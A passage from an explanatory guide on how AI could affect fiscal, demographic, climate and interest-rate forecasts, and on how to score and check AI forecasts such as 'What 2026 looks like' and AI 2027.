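The last two rows have the same growth, but their debts differ by 45% of GDP because of taxes. The richest fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, while Dynan and colleagues put the rate on AI's capital income at about 15%. Someone who forecasts AI's effect on growth without considering who receives the income could therefore be badly wrong about the debt.

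The estimates also assume that Congress lets spending shrink relative to the economy. In the first AI case, spending on the programmes Congress funds each year would fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues doubt this, since revenue and most kinds of spending outside the largest benefit programmes have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. If voters in a richer country want more spent on things like roads and the army, much of the 30-point gain disappears.

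Two other groups also expect AI to help the budget less than growth alone would suggest. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% within ten years. But longer lives, support for displaced workers, lower taxes on capital income, higher interest rates and an AI arms race could together offset more than half of that reduction. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), the Budget Lab at Yale found that debt would level off as a share of the economy in its most optimistic case, which has strong productivity growth without mass unemployment. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) adds that Congress might respond to job losses by taxing capital more, which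 would restore some of the lost revenue.

Estimates differ on how much growth would be enough to stabilize the debt. According to UA.News' *CBO chief estimates US needs 5–6% real GDP growth to stabilize debt*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said 3% would solve the problem, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is 3.5% to 4%, and CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, says 5% to 6%. Swagel's figure assumes interest rates of 4% to 5%. In the equation above, holding debt at 100% of GDP takes growth of 4.1% if the real rate is 2%, and 6.1% if it is 4%. Different assumptions about interest rates would therefore produce roughly this range of answers.

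### Population

In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations projects that world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 9.7 billion in 2050. Its demographers extend each country's past trends in fertility, mortality and migration, guided by what happened in other countries. They don't include a separate effect for AI.

AI can't change much of the total population projected for 2050, because about two-thirds of those people are already alive. Births are also partly predictable, because most of the women who will have children in the 2040s have already been born. The UN attributes 79% of the population growth it expects by 2054 to the present age structure.

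AI could still affect all three of the UN's assumptions:

- **Mortality.** Suppose AI leads to treatments that halve the death rate from 2040, which allows about ten years for trials if AGI arrives around 2030. With roughly 85 million deaths expected each year in the 2040s, about 400 million more people would be alive in 2050, or 4% of the total.
- **Fertility.** A fall in births needs no clinical trials. If births dropped a quarter below the projection from 2030, there would be about 650 million fewer people in 2050. But the direction is uncertain. People who fear for their jobs may put off having children, while cheap household robots and better fertility treatment might make parenthood easier.
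- **Migration.** This has little effect on the world total but a large one on individual countries. A country whose machines do the work of care assistants and fruit pickers may admit fewer foreign workers.

The cost of ageing depends on how much each worker produces as well as on the number of workers. If a country goes from three workers per retiree to two and each worker still produces the same amount, output per person falls by 11%. An extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year makes up for that in about 25 years. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Secular Stagnation?* (2017) that something like this had already happened. They found that output per person had not grown more slowly in countries that aged faster after 1990, and suggested that a shortage of younger workers had led companies to automate.

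The argument is about what a country can afford, but pensions also depend on who pays tax. American workers and employers fund Social Security mainly through a tax on wages. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* reports that the cost of Social Security and Medicare, the health programme for older people, will exceed their payroll taxes and premiums by an average of 5.2% of GDP between 2047 and 2056, compared with 2.7% this year. If robots replaced the missing workers, the country would be richer, but this gap could widen unless Congress found the money elsewhere.

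Better medicine could raise or lower the budget deficit, depending on how AI improves care. In *The Fiscal Frontier*, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) simulated AI's effects on death rates, the price of health care and how much care people need. By 2044, these effects raised the annual deficit by as much as 1.63% of GDP or lowered it by as much as 0.82%. A cure that keeps 80-year-olds alive adds years of pension payments, while software that makes scans cheaper saves money immediately.

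### Climate

AI is already increasing the electricity that data centres use, and it may later help people build cleaner technology. These two effects on the climate differ greatly in size.

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and would use about 945 by 2030, just under 3%. It expected annual carbon dioxide emissions from generating this electricity to rise from 180 million tonnes to about 300 million in 2035, or 500 million if companies adopt AI faster. Carollo and colleagues describe a further sharp rise in data-centre investment, so these projections may prove too low.

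This matters a good deal to an electricity company. The IEA expected data centres to account for nearly half of the growth in American demand to 2030. For the global temperature it matters very little. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. At 500 million tonnes a year for 25 years, data centres would emit 12.5 billion tonnes:

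0.0125 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.006°C.

The IEA estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as software that runs factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions in 2035 by about 5% of the energy sector's total, several times what data centres would add. It warned that these savings won't happen automatically, because many companies lack the data and skills, and people may use more energy once it becomes cheaper.

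Advanced AI might cut emissions much further by designing better batteries, reactors or ways to make steel. Suppose that world emissions would otherwise stay at 40 billion tonnes a year, but new technology cuts them steadily to zero between 2035 and 2050. That avoids 300 billion tonnes by 2050, or about 0.14°C of warming, and 2.3 trillion tonnes by 2100, or about 1°C. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* puts warming under governments' stated policies at about 2.5°C by 2100, so AI could change that forecast a lot while barely changing one for 2050.

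Power stations and steelworks last for decades, so even a perfect new design would replace the old ones slowly. An AI that could quickly build its own factories would speed this up.

Growth could also cancel the benefit. If world output grew by 10% a year, emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 9% a year to keep total emissions level, compared with about 2% a year recently. Even in the fastest-growing of the standard scenarios that climate scientists use, income per person rises by only about 3% a year, so none of them covers explosive growth, with either low or high emissions.

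### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Interest rates can respond as soon as lenders and borrowers expect a different future, while population and climate respond only after AI has changed something physical. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If most people expect this, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to infer from bond prices when investors expect transformative AI.

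The standard formula for the real interest rate is

*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g*.

Time preference, *ρ*, is the extra return people want just for waiting. Consumption growth is *g*. The curvature of utility, *γ*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar.

With a time preference of 1% and a curvature of 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. With a curvature of 2, the rates are 5% and 21%.

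A risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because people who may not be alive to enjoy their savings want more in return for lending. Each percentage point of yearly risk adds about one point to the rate. A risk of 1% a year, or about 26% over 30 years, would therefore raise a 3% rate to about 4%.

So whether investors expect AI to bring wealth or ruin, long-term real rates should be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted in an earlier forum post that rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within those decades or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

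### How much low rates can rule out

Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth soon, but weaker evidence that they think it improbable. Suppose that growth will stay at 2% for ten years and then, if transformative AI arrives, jump to 10% for the next twenty. With the same time preference of 1% and curvature of 1, the real rate on a 30-year bond depends on the probability investors give to that jump:

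| Probability of the jump | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is worth most in futures where growth disappoints. Investors who see a 20% chance of a boom still price the bond mainly for the other 80%. If they also saw a 20% chance of no growth at all for 30 years, the rate would be back at 3.0%. A one-in-five chance of transformative AI within ten years is therefore consistent with bond prices, but a forecaster who gives it a 90% chance has to explain why investors haven't priced it in.

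Someone who disagrees with bond markets might answer that betting against them is hard. An investor who expects rates to rise can sell long-term bonds, but she profits only when others come to agree with her, which could take years. If she expects extinction, she may not have time to spend the profit.

Other replies dispute the formula itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth affect saving differently. If AI only made today's goods cheaper, people would have less reason to save for them. If it led to a treatment in 2045 that added twenty healthy years of life, they might save a lot to afford it. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, since their choices matter only in the futures where they survive.

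The formula also treats everyone as one average consumer, which leaves out differences in whose income grows. An office worker who expects AI to make the country richer but her own job worthless would save more.

### What bond prices did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied how yields on US government bonds (the interest rates that bond prices imply) moved around the release of major AI models. Yields fell, though they should have risen if the releases had persuaded investors that faster growth was coming. Under a simple economic model, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had lowered their growth forecasts, had come to think extinction less likely, or both.

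The later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), makes the first explanation harder to believe. It covers 30 releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-protected, fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the releases that were good news about AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast. It would be odd if investors expected less growth when AI was improving faster than people had thought.

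*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes the average fall as robust, and *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether the fall means investors became pessimistic about growth. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the asset manager PIMCO suggests two other explanations. AI may make people save more as a precaution, and it may make investors less worried about government debt.

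Precaution can easily lower interest rates by more than faster expected growth raises them. When growth is uncertain, the formula subtracts a further ½ × *γ*² × *σ*², where *σ* is the standard deviation of yearly growth. Suppose the curvature *γ* is 2, and good news about AI raises expected growth by half a point but also raises the standard deviation from 2% to 10%. The faster growth adds 1 point to the interest rate and the added uncertainty subtracts about 1.9, so the rate falls by about 0.9 points.

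In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi found little evidence that changes in uncertainty about overall growth explained the fall. This counts against the simplest version of the precautionary explanation. But workers can become much less sure of their own incomes even when the outlook for the whole economy is no less certain, so fears about jobs could still have contributed.

The release studies suggest that investors take AI seriously enough to move long-term yields. They don't show what probability investors give to transformative AI, and the direction in which yields moved suggests that better AI doesn't necessarily raise rates. Forecasts for the next few years should allow for rates moving either way. If growth reached 10%, the case for much higher rates would be far stronger, because companies would compete to borrow for new chips, power plants and factories.

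### Saving and pensions

The budget forecast also depends on how much households save. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) projects that the personal saving rate will rise from 5.1% in 2026 to 6.6% in 2036, which would help Americans buy the government's growing debt. Dynan and colleagues note that households would tend to spend more now if they expected faster income growth or if AI had raised the value of their shares. The government would then have to rely more on foreign lenders. Worried households would save more, so the saving forecast depends on whether people expect to gain from AI or lose their jobs to it.

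How much a person needs to save depends on how AI changes the economy. Today's savings will matter little if AI makes nearly everyone rich, but they could be most of what a former office worker has to live on if AI lowers wages while profits rise sharply. Running short of money in the second case is much worse than having saved too much in the first, so uncertainty about AI is a poor reason to stop saving for retirement. It may be a reason to own some shares as well as bonds, since shares give a saver a claim on company profits.

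A pension fund has to assume an interest rate to work out how much to hold today. To pay $100 in 30 years, after allowing for inflation, it needs $55 now if it earns 2% a year and $31 if it earns 4%. A fund that assumed 4% because its managers expected an AI boom would have little more than half of what it needed if the boom never came and it earned only 2%. Longer lives would make the shortfall worse, because at 2%, paying a pension for 30 years instead of 20 costs about 37% more.

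### Which forecasts depend most on date and speed

The table ranks the four forecasts by how much they would change by about 2050. It uses the worked examples above, so the sizes are only illustrative.

| Forecast | If the change comes 15 years later | If the change is faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interest rates | The 30-year real rate is 4.3% instead of 8.3% | It is 8.3% if growth jumps to 10%, and 5.0% if growth rises only to 5% |
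| 2. Public debt | Debt is 136% of GDP instead of 112% | Debt is 85% if growth is 5% instead of 3.5%, provided interest rates stay at 2% |
| 3. Climate | The world loses the whole 0.14°C benefit by 2050 | Reaching zero emissions in 5 years instead of 15 avoids a further 0.09°C |
| 4. Population | The extra 400 million people aren't alive in 2050 | Halving the death rate instead of cutting it by a quarter adds about 200 million |

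Interest rates would move much less than the table shows if investors weren't certain of the boom. Climate and population rank close together, and changes in fertility could reverse their order. For a forecast to 2100, climate probably belongs above debt, because a 15-year delay in ending emissions would add about 0.27°C of warming that lasts for centuries, while Congress can change taxes and spending at any time.

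The first two rows are also connected in a way that could hurt the budget. Investors may demand higher interest rates as soon as they expect a boom, but the government collects the extra revenue only when the boom comes. Suppose the real interest rate rises to 4% now but growth rises from 1.7% to 3.5% only after 15 years. Debt then reaches about 204% of GDP after 25 years, compared with 159% if neither had changed. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the government keeps paying the old rates until its existing bonds mature.

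## Checking a forecast and recognising common errors

Nobody can check a forecast of public debt in 2056 for another thirty years. Forecasts about AI itself are easier to test, because some of the most detailed ones cover the years up to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one in 2021 and another with colleagues in 2025.

### A 2021 story about 2026

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described 2022 as realistically as he could, assumed those events had happened, and repeated the process for each year up to 2026. He posted it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

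| Subject | Kokotajlo's expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train by 2023 | Roughly right |
| AI | By 2025, developers care less about bigger models than about letting models run longer before they answer | Right |
| AI | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, in 2025 | Happened in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing an AI |
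| AI | Assistants do valuable work in 2026 | Right |
| AI | Developers get there by training models on games | Wrong: they used coding, mathematics and web research |
| Society | The United States and China fight over chips in 2024 | Right, but US export controls began in 2022 |
| Society | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong: it got worse |
| Society | Growth in chatbot use slows in 2024 | Wrong |
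| Society | Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election | Wrong |
| Society | AI propaganda helps split the internet into ideological territories by 2026 | Mostly wrong |
| Society | AI has not visibly sped up world growth by 2026 | Right |

His predictions were much more accurate about AI than about society. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside assessment of the claims for 2022 to 2024, found the same pattern. Of 35 claims, it graded 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. (The published totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 claims fully right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

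The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, so another grader could easily get different totals. For example, Kokotajlo had written that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024. The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed.

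In that interview he explained some of his errors. He had assumed that technology companies would keep using moderation to push users towards left-wing views, and that conservatives would build a separate internet in response. Instead, several companies became more neutral or changed sides. He had also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but had not worked out that processing the video would cost a lot and bring in little revenue.

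He is less sure that he was wrong about propaganda. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he thinks its effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. A forecaster shouldn't get credit for a claim that nobody can check, even if it may be true.

Collier asked how much this record should count in favour of his later predictions, and he answered that it should count for something, but not everything. The 2021 story described AI progressing from predicting text to acting as an agent. His 2025 scenario continues until AI automates its own development and then becomes superintelligent, and nobody has a record of predicting changes of that kind.

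### AI 2027 after twenty months

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. To avoid singling out a real company, Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave the lead to a fictional one. These are some of their claims that graders have since been able to check:

| Subject | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI | A public model trained with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025 | The largest known run used about half as many |
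| AI | AI that finds serious security flaws on its own by early 2027 | About a year early |
| AI | The speed-up in AI progress that comes from AI itself | About five months ahead in November 2026, if METR's estimate is right |
| Business | Annualised revenue of $18 billion at the leading company by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Business | A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | Reached by October |
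| Business | A lead of 3 to 9 months over rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Society | China starts to nationalise AI research in 2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Society | Much more public concern about AI | No increase in the survey used for grading |
| Society | Turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers by late 2026 | Partly right |

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20% since late 2022. Much of that period came before AI could do a junior engineer's work, so AI is probably not the only cause. The Stanford research institute SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and thinks AI may be part of the reason. According to the news site Forkast,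 a July brief from SIEPR found that AI's effect on total employment was still small.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They use this figure to stretch the scenario's calendar. A stage that the scenario reaches after 20 months takes

20 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 27 months

at 75% of the pace, and 33 months at 60%. Counting from April 2025, that gives July 2027 and January 2028, which is about where they put an automated coder by this method.

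The measured pace depends a good deal on how graders average the results. For 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction. The figure rose to 75% or 84% when they averaged over individual predictions, because almost half of those concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The result also fell when they revised their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers at the start.

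A single figure for pace also can't correct a forecast that puts events in the wrong order. In April 2026 the independent *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) classed 27 of 53 claims as confirmed, ahead or on track, though 10 of those were only on track and hadn't yet come true. Most claims about AI's abilities were behind schedule, while several about security and government were ahead of schedule. If dangerous hacking arrives before the general ability that was supposed to produce it, slowing the whole forecast by the same factor will give the wrong date for at least one of them.

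### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote a story about the coming decades, based on a median date of about 2036 for transformative AI. In the story, reliable assistants for simple tasks do not become as normal as Google until close to 2030. Kokotajlo replied that the story's 2020s looked like what he would expect if progress towards AGI stopped immediately. By April 2023 Hobbhahn thought his timelines were too long and expected much of what he had put in the 2030s to happen before 2030.

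He was right to change his mind about assistants, given how many people already use chatbots. His expectation that AI would change digital work long before physical work has held up better. His predictions for the 2030s remain untested, and his change of mind doesn't show that they were wrong.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a larger test, which scores a survey of 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

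| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineering, where a human expert scores 1 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
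| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even if they had started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed it would triple, they would have predicted only $19 billion.

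They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but they were no more accurate. If someone predicts next year's test results well, that is therefore little reason to trust their date for AGI.

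A detailed model can also predict progress that is too slow because of one bad input. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on earlier models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. The models came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one.

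Kokotajlo argues that, over the past decade, "sensible moderates" have done worse than people who expected rapid progress. The results above mostly support him, at least on AI's abilities and revenue. But he also says Dario Amodei and a few others at AI companies expected AGI to have arrived by now. And people still read the 2021 story partly because so much of it came true, while nobody grades the forgotten bold forecasts.

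### What one result proves

Scoring is simpler when a forecaster gives a probability. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose that two people forecast whether a SAR will exist by the end of 2027:

| Forecast | Score if there is no SAR | Score if there is a SAR |
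|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.8² = 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 |

A single result will make one forecast look much better than the other, but it proves little. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should move to 75% confidence in the higher one if a SAR arrives, because that forecast assigned the event three times the probability. If no SAR arrives, they should move to 67% confidence in the lower one, which assigned that outcome twice the probability (80% rather than 40%).

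Luck also affects scores. If the true chance is 20%, the person who said 60% will still get the better score one time in five. Over ten unrelated questions of the same kind, that person would get the better overall score only about 3% of the time.

However, nobody has ten unrelated questions about AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts in this field have resolved to show whether events that forecasters call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. Yearly predictions produce a record faster. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. It counts a prediction that comes true after its year as a miss. This rule is harsh but sensible, because otherwise a forecaster could wait indefinitely to be right.

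### When the condition fails

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition holds. Suppose a writer thinks a takeoff by 2040 is 80% likely, and publishes a list of predictions that assumes there won't be one, as Kokotajlo did in 2021. By her own estimate, there is an 80% chance that the list can never be scored. If she were certain of a takeoff, she could publish a careless list without expecting anyone to be able to score it.

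The AI Futures Project's dates, which assume no deliberate slowdown, have a similar problem. Lifland and colleagues admit that they weren't clear about this assumption before August 2026. Their supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. If a slowdown happens, nobody will be able to score those earlier dates fairly.

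Anthropic's training delay shouldn't void the forecast, because the project itself estimates that the delay sets progress back by only days. If 2027 ends without a SAR, defenders of the forecast could still blame the delay, and critics could call that an excuse.

A forecaster can avoid the argument by writing down beforehand what would void her forecast, such as a six-month halt to training at the three largest developers, and naming someone to judge whether it has happened. She should also publish an unconditional probability, which can be scored whatever happens. Suppose she allows for a possible slowdown and gives a 45% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027. If none arrives by then, her score is 0.45², or about 0.20, whether the cause was a pause or a technical obstacle.

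### Indicators and bets

People can check a forecast before its final date by watching interim indicators. The best indicators are events to which forecasters with rival views assign very different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks a SAR is 40% likely in 2027. If one is coming that year, she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will reliably complete three-week software tasks by the end of 2026. If not, she puts that chance at 15%. She should raise her 40% to 73% if AI reaches this milestone on time, and lower it to 24% if it doesn't.

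The three-week figure comes from the model behind *AI 2027* and is the length of task AI would be able to do if it kept up with the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that, in their newer model, AI would need to handle tasks about a year long to keep up. A forecaster who uses task length as an indicator therefore has to say which model she means. Otherwise, a two-month result could count as a success under the older model and a failure under the newer one.

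Predictions by AI companies need checking too. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines that phrase precisely enough to test the prediction, sets out what would have to happen beforehand, and argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

People can also set indicators for their own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding an interactive web page for a complex economic model by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. The staff member gave it a 5% chance of turning data into a publishable article by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. Someone in another occupation could list five of their own tasks and estimate when AI will be able to do each one.

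*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists an easy task and a hard task in each of five fields, and gives AI an 80% chance of completing each easy task that year and a 20% chance of completing each hard one. If these forecasts are well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easy tasks and one of the hard ones. If it completed all ten, that would show that the forecaster had expected too little of AI.

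Bets force people to agree on definitions. Before betting on Alexander's forecast for knowledge work, a reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted "knowledge work" clearly defined and new jobs to count. Betting market prices can also expose a weak claim early. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave only a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research.

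People who expect AI to kill everyone or make everyone rich have little use for winnings afterwards, so a sceptic who bets against them has to pay first. Suppose a sceptic gives a believer $1,000 today, and the believer pays back $2,000 in 2028 if no SAR exists by the end of 2027. The believer thinks a SAR is 60% likely by then, so she expects to repay 0.4 × $2,000 = $800. The sceptic thinks it is 20% likely, so he expects to receive 0.8 × $2,000 = $1,600. Both expect to gain, provided the sceptic trusts the believer to repay.

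### Common errors

1. *Reading a median as a deadline.* In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay to a "doom timeline", from 2027 to the 2030s. But 2027 had been the most likely year for AI to automate coding, and Kokotajlo pointed out that his group's timelines were already longer than that when *AI 2027* appeared. Alexander had subtitled Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The sign of this error is a year with no probability attached, often next to a word like "delayed". The remedy is to ask for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. In the August forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 10% date for an automated coder was January 2027, ten months before his median. If there is still none in December 2027, an outcome he thought about as likely as a coin landing heads will have happened.

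2. *Changing the threshold between forecasts.* Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030 for a "superhuman coder". In August 2026 it was January 2030 for an automated coder. His view seems not to have changed, but an automated coder is somewhat easier to build, so he had become slightly more cautious. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of one definition can move survey answers by 10 to 15 years. Even a date can be unclear. In a reply to wingspan (2025), in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, Lifland explained that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, which he had never said. Two dates for "AGI" with no definitions are a warning sign. A reader should compare them only after checking that both describe the same event.

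3. *Counting forecasters who share sources as independent.* The three methods that agreed in August on a date for an automated coder were less independent than Kokotajlo thought. He had partly deferred to Lifland when he estimated how fast AI's help to engineers was growing, and Lifland had seen the results of one simple model before choosing his own inputs for it. If the errors of ten forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as reliable as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent forecasts. When several people cite the same report, the remedy is to group their forecasts by the evidence behind them and count each piece of evidence once.

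4. *Letting each new report swing the whole picture.* A forecaster makes this mistake if her date jumps by years after one report and back again after the next. Before reading a report, she should decide how much more likely each possible result would be if AI were close. A result twice as likely in a world where a SAR arrives in 2027 as in one where it doesn't should raise a 30% forecast to 46%, not to 90%. A result that her model called nearly impossible justifies a bigger change, but it should also make her doubt the model. And if she already expects the next report to bring her date forward, she should move it now.

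5. *Holding short timelines while leaving every other prediction on trend.* The average forecast on Metaculus has put AGI about five years away. Yet the median forecasts in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* have American employment up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down only 4% in 2035. These could be consistent if the diffusion gap is long, if the site's definition of AGI is too easy to meet, or if different people answered the two questions. The sign is an early date for AGI in the same document as ordinary figures for jobs, growth and pensions. The forecaster should give her reason for leaving each figure alone, or change it.

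6. *Planning for one date only.* A plan has this fault if it makes sense only when AI arrives in a particular year. The remedy is to test it against an early, a middle and a late date. By Brendan Halstead's August dates for an automated coder, a two-year programming course that starts now would end long after his 10% date (January 2027), just before his median and more than twenty years before his 90% date. Planners can also tie some decisions to events instead of dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest adjusting workforce policy when job losses or productivity changes appear, and security measures when AI gains abilities that change the risks.
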